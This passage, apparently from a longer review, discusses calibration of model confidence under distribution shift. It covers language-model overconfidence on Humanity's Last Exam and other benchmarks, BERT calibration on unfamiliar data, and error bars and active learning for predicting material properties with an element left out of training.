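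Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had the models rate how much effort each task took. They reversed this rating, so that low effort predicted success, and compared it with accuracy in the same way. On average, the reversed rating was close to accuracy on the standard tasks and 13 points above it on the hard ones. Reported effort therefore reflected difficulty better than stated confidence did, though it still overpredicted success on the hard tasks for ten of the twelve models.

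Repeated sampling can do better still. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of confidence on scientific questions and mathematics, from simple recall to problems with many steps. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values and had little relation to accuracy in most models. The researchers point out that ECE mainly reflects accuracy when this happens, as it did in Chhikara's results. Confidence measured as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed was well calibrated, even on long problems. Overconfidence on hard questions can therefore be avoided, but this method requires generating many answers to each question.

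This comparison of standard and hard tasks cannot separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. BIG-Bench has been public for longer than many of the hard benchmarks, so its questions are more likely to have been in the models' training data.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions on subjects from mathematics to ancient languages. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) made it hard by accepting only questions that several leading models had failed. They also reported calibration, so HLE is one of the few tests on which readers can follow calibration from early 2025 onwards.

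Their measure is not ECE but the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}$$

With the same bins, RMS calibration error is never lower than ECE, because squaring gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight. If half of a model's predictions fall in bins with no gap and half in bins with a 40-point gap, ECE is 20% and RMS error is 28%. So an RMS error of 40% on HLE isn't directly comparable with an ECE of 0.40 on another test.

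When the benchmark was released, eight models answered 2.7% to 13.4% of the questions correctly, with RMS calibration errors of 73% to 89%. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and an error of 89%, and o1 had 8.0% and 83%. These errors must be almost entirely overconfidence, because underconfidence can't be large when nearly every answer is wrong.

Phan and colleagues regard such errors as a sign of hallucination, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that either can occur without the other. A model that always gave false answers with 0% confidence would have no calibration error, and one that always gave true answers with 0% confidence would have an error of 100%.

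Calibration error has fallen as accuracy has risen. In November 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page listed both figures for 53 models, which the table groups by accuracy.

| Accuracy | Models | Average accuracy | Average RMS error | Range of RMS errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 22 | 6% | 80% | 69–89% |
| 10% to 40% | 25 | 22% | 58% | 34–82% |
| Over 40% | 6 | 46% | 42% | 20–51% |

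The most accurate of these models was right 54.8% of the time, with a calibration error of 39%. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists leaderboard results as of February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% and 46%, and Kimi K2.5 had 24.4% and 67%. Accuracy has continued to rise, and Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80.2% of the questions in HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, but that result does not include calibration.

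From the first group to the last, average accuracy rises by 40 points and average RMS calibration error falls by 38. Calibration could therefore have improved with almost no change in confidence, because the exam became easier for the models. But the RMS error is only an upper limit on the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence may have fallen somewhat.

Some models did adjust their confidence. Two models had an accuracy of about 46.5%, but one had a calibration error of 20% and the other 51%. The first model's mean confidence was therefore at most about 67%, while the second's was about 97% if it was equally overconfident at every confidence level.

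How researchers selected and checked the questions also affects these figures. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence, and a researcher keeps only the 200 it gets wrong. On those 200, the model is overconfident by 80 percentage points. HLE's filter has a similar effect on the models Phan and colleagues used for filtering, but a weaker one on later models.

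Wrong answer keys also raise the measured error, because a confident correct answer then counts as a confident mistake. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models were 7 to 10 points more accurate on average with the verified version. If their confidence stayed the same, the signed gap would fall by the same amount. That is a small part of an 80-point error but up to half of a 20-point error.

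### What "out of distribution" means for a web-trained model

Researchers who fine-tune BERT on SNLI know which sentence pairs they used. But large language models train on much of the web, and developers rarely disclose exactly what the training data contain. For these models, "out of distribution" can mean at least three things.

- The questions differ from those in a known, later stage of training, as arithmetic did for the estimators trained on trivia. Researchers can check this, but it doesn't show that the model itself has never seen such questions.
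- The exact questions were not in the training data, perhaps because someone wrote them later. They may still be very like questions that were. A sum with new numbers is a new question but a familiar task.
- The training data contain little that resembles the questions. This is closest to the usual meaning, but outsiders can't measure it without access to the data.

HLE was designed to have questions that were new in the second sense. It required original questions that a web search could not easily answer, and removed some that models could answer only with a search tool. But the questions have been public since 2025, so later models may have trained on them. Scale Labs keeps a private set to check for this, but does not publish results on it. The exam may therefore have become both easier and more familiar, which makes it hard to tell which change improved calibration.

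Similar doubts apply to the easy tests. Michael and colleagues note that the answers to SciQ are especially likely to be in the models' training data. If so, SciQ is easy partly because the models were trained on its answers.

### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

A better experiment would compare familiar and unfamiliar questions on which the model is equally accurate. Researchers could randomly split a large collection of subjects in half and train one copy of a model on each half. Every subject would then be familiar to one copy and unfamiliar to the other. The researchers would sample several answers to each question, form groups of familiar and unfamiliar questions with the same accuracy, and compare the model's confidence on the two groups.

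Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% on both a familiar and an unfamiliar group of questions. If its mean confidence is 68% on both, difficulty explains the overconfidence. If its mean confidence is 68% on the familiar questions and 80% on the unfamiliar ones, unfamiliarity adds 12 points of overconfidence. Researchers would need fresh answers to make this comparison, because a group selected for low accuracy includes questions the model got wrong by chance, and its accuracy on them tends to rise on a second attempt.

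A developer could run a check that takes less work by testing a model on familiar questions of varying difficulty and fitting a line that predicts the signed gap from accuracy. For example, the line from LifeEval predicts a gap of about +11 points at 40% accuracy. If the model had 40% accuracy and a gap of +25 points on an unfamiliar test of the same kind, difficulty would not explain about 14 of those points.

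Michael and colleagues came close to such a comparison when they checked whether models had memorised the life tables behind LifeEval. Using Claude Sonnet 4 to search 8,261 answers for signs of this, they found strong evidence in 22% and none in 51%. In the answers with none, the hard-easy effect was almost unchanged, averaging 0.73 for the chat models and 0.20 for the reasoning models, so memorised tables don't cause the effect. But a model can use a memorised table without its answer showing it, and they did not match the two kinds of answer for accuracy, so the check can't show whether unfamiliarity adds to overconfidence.

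Dan and Roth did not design their BERT experiments for this purpose, but the results include some closer matches. In each pair below, two models have nearly equal accuracy on the same test set, but only the first was trained on data from the same source as the test set.

| Test set | Model and training data | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterPPDB | Tiny, trained on TwitterPPDB | 84.6% | 6.3% |
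| | Tiny, trained on QQP | 86.0% | 8.9% |
| TwitterPPDB | BERT, trained on TwitterPPDB | 88.8% | 5.7% |
| | BERT, trained on QQP | 87.4% | 7.6% |
| MNLI | Tiny, trained on MNLI | 69.7% | 3.6% |
| | BERT, trained on SNLI | 69.9% | 7.3% |

Calibration error is 2 to 4 points higher on unfamiliar data in every pair. Difficulty can't explain this, since accuracy is nearly the same. But the differences are small, and the models in the last pair also differ in size.

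Results for newer models are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that calibration with RLCR was worse on one unfamiliar dataset than on equally difficult mathematics, but not on two others. The clearest sign that something besides difficulty worsens calibration comes from the probe trained on French questions. When it was tested in Russian, its ECE rose far more than the language model's accuracy fell.

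## Predicting properties of materials with an element left out of training

Materials scientists use models to predict numerical properties, such as the energy change when a compound forms. A predicted number is almost never exactly right, so the model gives an error bar, a range that should contain the true value, instead of a probability of being correct. Scientists use these error bars to decide which materials to study next, and those materials are often unlike the training data.

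### Calibration for error bars

Suppose a model predicts a value of −1.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If its errors follow a normal distribution, its 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, from −1.66 to −1.34. As in conformal prediction, the share of such intervals that contain the true value is called the coverage. The error bars are calibrated at this level if the coverage is 90%. If only 600 of 1,000 intervals contain the true value, the model is overconfident, and if 980 do, it is underconfident. Like a low ECE, correct coverage is not enough on its own, because a model could achieve it by giving every prediction the same wide interval.

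Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, adjusted the prediction intervals of five methods to cover the true value for exactly 90% of held-out images similar to the training images. In one task, networks counted cells in synthetic microscope images. Coverage stayed close to 90% on new images of the same kind, but an ensemble's coverage fell to about 59% when the training images had 50 to 150 cells and the test images had 1 to 200. None of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any of six datasets with realistic shifts.

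### Choosing the next experiment

Active learning is a way to get more from a limited number of experiments. *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* (Nair and Foppa, 2026) describes the usual loop. Researchers train a model on a small set of materials with known properties and apply it to a pool of candidates. They pick a few candidates, measure or simulate their properties, add them to the training data and retrain. They repeat this until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

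A common rule for choosing experiments is to pick the candidates with the widest error bars. This works well if the model would learn most from those candidates. If the error bars are narrow where the model is badly wrong, experiments go to materials that the model already predicts well.

The rule can also fail when the error bars are accurate. Nair and Foppa warn that it can favour extreme outliers, such as highly distorted crystal structures, that provide little information about the materials of interest. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) similarly argue in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* that the data most informative about a model's parameters may not be the most useful for improving the predictions people need.

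### Fluorine and iron

In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) tested error bars on compounds containing an element absent from the training data. They used ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms, bonds and bond angles. The data came from JARVIS, a database of quantum-mechanical calculations. They trained one set of models on about 56,000 compounds without fluorine and another on about 58,000 without iron.

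The models predicted formation energy, which is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, and bandgap, which helps determine how well a material conducts electricity. The table gives the mean absolute error on familiar compounds and on compounds containing the element left out of training. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

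| Property | Missing element | Error on familiar compounds | Error on compounds with the element | R² on compounds with the element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy (eV per atom) | Fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 | −0.64 |
| | Iron | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.99 |
| Bandgap (eV) | Fluorine | 0.137 | 1.244 | −7.07 |
| | Iron | 0.155 | 0.171 | 0.03 |

The error on formation energy rose thirtyfold when fluorine was left out of training but less than doubled when iron was, so a new element alone does not predict failure. The iron bandgaps are a less clear success than their mean error suggests, because an R² of 0.03 means the model explained almost none of the variation between compounds. Many of these compounds may have bandgaps near zero, which would keep the mean error low even if the model predicted the larger ones poorly.

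Dale and colleagues chose these elements because an earlier study had found that ALIGNN failed on fluorine and succeeded on iron. That study, *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024), left out one element at a time from another database, the Materials Project. ALIGNN's R² for formation energy was above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. The worst results were mainly for nonmetals such as hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

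Models can often handle a new element because they describe atoms by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so iron resembles its neighbours. Li, Rubungo and colleagues also measured whether test compounds lay in regions that the training data covered well. When they left out magnesium, 76% of its compounds lay inside those regions, but when they left out oxygen, 87% of its compounds lay outside them, and predictions for these had an R² close to zero.

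Dale and colleagues also tested predictions of how well molecules dissolve in water, but the results are hard to interpret. The reported error was 1.768 on the training molecules and only 0.059 on new molecules of the same kind. A model normally does at least as well on its training data as on new data, so one of these figures may be wrong. The OOD test also had only 56 molecules.

### Two ways to get error bars

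Dale and colleagues computed error bars for ALIGNN in two ways. One was a retrained ensemble, in which they trained five models from different random starting points and used the standard deviation of the predictions as the error bar.

The perturbed-weight ensemble needs only one trained model. The researchers changed its weights in small steps along two directions and kept every version whose average loss on the training data stayed below a threshold. They calculated the mean and standard deviation of each weight across these versions, drew new models from the resulting normal distributions, and used the standard deviation of their predictions. (The paper gives the number of models as 500 in one place and 50 in another.)

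For formation energy, the threshold was about 30 times the original model's loss, so the perturbed models were less accurate and disagreed more. Their wider error bars fitted the fluorine compounds better but were unnecessarily wide for familiar ones. The better fit may reflect the high threshold more than any ability to recognise unfamiliar compounds. Dale and colleagues note that there is no established way to choose the threshold.

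As with image classifiers, neither ensemble can detect an error that all its members share. The members probably share an error on fluorine compounds, because Li, Rubungo and colleagues found that all five kinds of model they tested overestimated the formation energies of these compounds. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) warns of the same problem in models that simulate atoms.

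### Corrections fitted on familiar compounds

Dale and colleagues then corrected the error bars in two ways, using only the errors on familiar test compounds. The linear correction replaces each standard deviation $\sigma$ with

$$\sigma_{\text{new}} = a\sigma + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the values that minimise the sum of $\ln \sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + r^2/\sigma_{\text{new}}^2$ over the test compounds, and $r$ is the prediction error. The logarithm penalises wide error bars and the other term penalises errors that are large for their error bars. The method comes from *Calibrated bootstrap for uncertainty quantification in regression models* (2021), which found that the raw standard deviation of an ensemble is a poor error bar and that calibration improves it greatly. The other correction is a small neural network that takes a prediction and its standard deviation and produces a new standard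 deviation.

A correction that improves error bars for familiar compounds can worsen them for unfamiliar ones. In an invented example, the raw error bars are too wide for familiar compounds, so the fitted correction multiplies all error bars by 0.6.

| Compounds | Standard deviation of errors | Raw error bar | Coverage of raw 90% intervals | Corrected error bar | Coverage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
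| Familiar | 0.03 | 0.05 | 99% | 0.03 | 90% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.50 | 0.50 | 90% | 0.30 | 68% |

The raw error bars are ten times as wide for unfamiliar compounds, but the errors are about 17 times as large. No single multiplier can calibrate both groups unless error bars and errors grow by the same factor. For formation energies with fluorine left out of training, the error bars would have to grow about thirtyfold to match the errors. Likewise, raising the confidence of underconfident image classifiers to suit ordinary pictures made calibration worse on unfamiliar ones. If the raw error bars are too narrow for familiar compounds, however, the multiplier widens them, which usually helps on unfamiliar compounds too.

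Good calibration on familiar compounds was a poor guide to calibration on unfamiliar ones. For formation energy, with fluorine left out of training, the neural network almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar compounds, but the linear correction did slightly better on fluorine compounds. For bandgaps, the linear correction failed on familiar compounds, because their errors were not normally distributed, but it still improved calibration on unfamiliar ones.

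### Active learning against random selection

To test whether the error bars were useful, Dale and colleagues set aside 20% of the compounds with the missing element for testing, 217 with fluorine and 163 with iron. They added between 5% and 100% of the remaining compounds to the original training data, choosing either those with the widest error bars or random ones, and retrained the model. They repeated each experiment five times.

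- For formation energies of fluorine compounds, random selection did as well as or better than every uncertainty-based method until they had added about 20% of the pool. The perturbed-weight ensemble did not beat it until about 50%.
- For formation energies of iron compounds, the retrained ensemble was consistently better than random selection, but by less than the variation between repeats.
- For bandgaps of fluorine compounds, no uncertainty-based method beat random selection.
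- For bandgaps of iron compounds, several methods were better on average, again with overlapping error bars.

Correcting the error bars made little difference. If $a$ is positive, the linear correction leaves the compounds in the same order, so the rule picks the same ones. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) likewise found that rescaling all error bars together changed their size but did not make them match the actual errors any better. The active learning paper's title suggests that poor calibration might explain why active learning fails, but for this selection rule, poor ranking of the compounds is a more direct explanation.

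The ranking was probably also noisy, because a standard deviation calculated from only five models is typically off by about a third, even if the predictions are normally distributed.

Fluorine may also be a case where the choice of compounds matters little. With 5% of the pool (43 compounds), the error on formation energy had already fallen to about 0.3 eV per atom, from 1.09 with no fluorine compounds. If the model's main fault is overestimating the formation energy of nearly all fluorine compounds, almost any sample will reveal this, and a random one may represent the rest better than the most uncertain compounds do.

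### Is the cause in the data?

Dale and colleagues repeated the experiment with random forests, which average many separately built decision trees, and XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects earlier errors. They measured uncertainty by the disagreement between one model of each kind. For formation energy, random selection again matched or beat selection by uncertainty with both elements. For the bandgaps of iron compounds, selection by uncertainty was better once 20% of the pool had been added. They argue that the problem therefore lies at least partly in the data, not only in the models' capacity.

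Choosing training data by disagreement between models can work well when the pool comes from the same distribution as the test data. In *On the redundancy in large material datasets* (Li, Persaud and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with the same pair of models, training on 30% to 35% of such a pool chosen by disagreement gave the same accuracy on formation energy as training on 70% to 90% chosen at random. But those pools contained tens of thousands of compounds or more, and the initial models had seen only 1% to 2% of them, so there was much more to gain from choosing well.

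The comparison between architectures is weaker evidence. Besides using the same data, the neural networks and the tree models used the same selection rule and relied on disagreement between models, and either of these could explain why they failed in the same way. The committee also had only two members, so its disagreement is a crude measure of uncertainty.

Active learning can succeed on unfamiliar molecules with a different method. In *Out-of-distribution evaluation of active learning pipelines for molecular property prediction*, Yin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a network that estimated its own uncertainty, without an ensemble, on one collection of molecules and chose additions from a more varied one. When they added 50 molecules at a time, choosing by uncertainty beat the final accuracy of random selection with only 37% as many additions. With 500 at a time, the advantage appeared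 only in the early rounds.

The advantage over random selection also depended on the initial data. It was about 0.05 kcal/mol when the network started with only molecules made of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, and about 0.1 kcal/mol when it started with an equally large but more varied set. Yin, Gao and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to poorer uncertainty estimates. In *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Tan, 2025), training designed to estimate uncertainty reduced prediction errors by an average of 70.6% in difficult OOD tests.

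The experiment therefore supports the claim that the data are part of the cause, but it cannot show how large a part. It covers only two elements, chosen because the outcome was largely known, and five repeats are too few to tell most of the methods apart.

### Measuring unfamiliarity directly

Dale and colleagues suggest that future work estimate uncertainty from the input features instead of from disagreement between predictions. In *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* (Yin, Panapitiya and colleagues, 2023), methods that measure distance from the training molecules did best on unfamiliar ones. However, one of the tests checked whether uncertainty rose as molecules became less similar to the training set, which favours distance-based methods. Active learning with such a method was only slightly better than random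 selection.

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors that use the internal features of materials models. The best had an average AUROC of only 0.531 for separating unfamiliar materials from familiar ones. For three of the five prediction tasks, even a classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups did no better than chance. The models' features apparently did not retain the differences between the groups, as also happens with some image classifiers.

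But in 111 of the 264 tests, the models were at least as accurate on the unfamiliar materials, so there was no rise in error to detect. Where error did rise, detectors based on distance or density tended to do better when the rise was larger. Yu and colleagues also set aside the materials that each detector flagged as most unusual. On average, this gave 14% to 37% of the improvement over random selection that a perfect ranking of the errors would have given.
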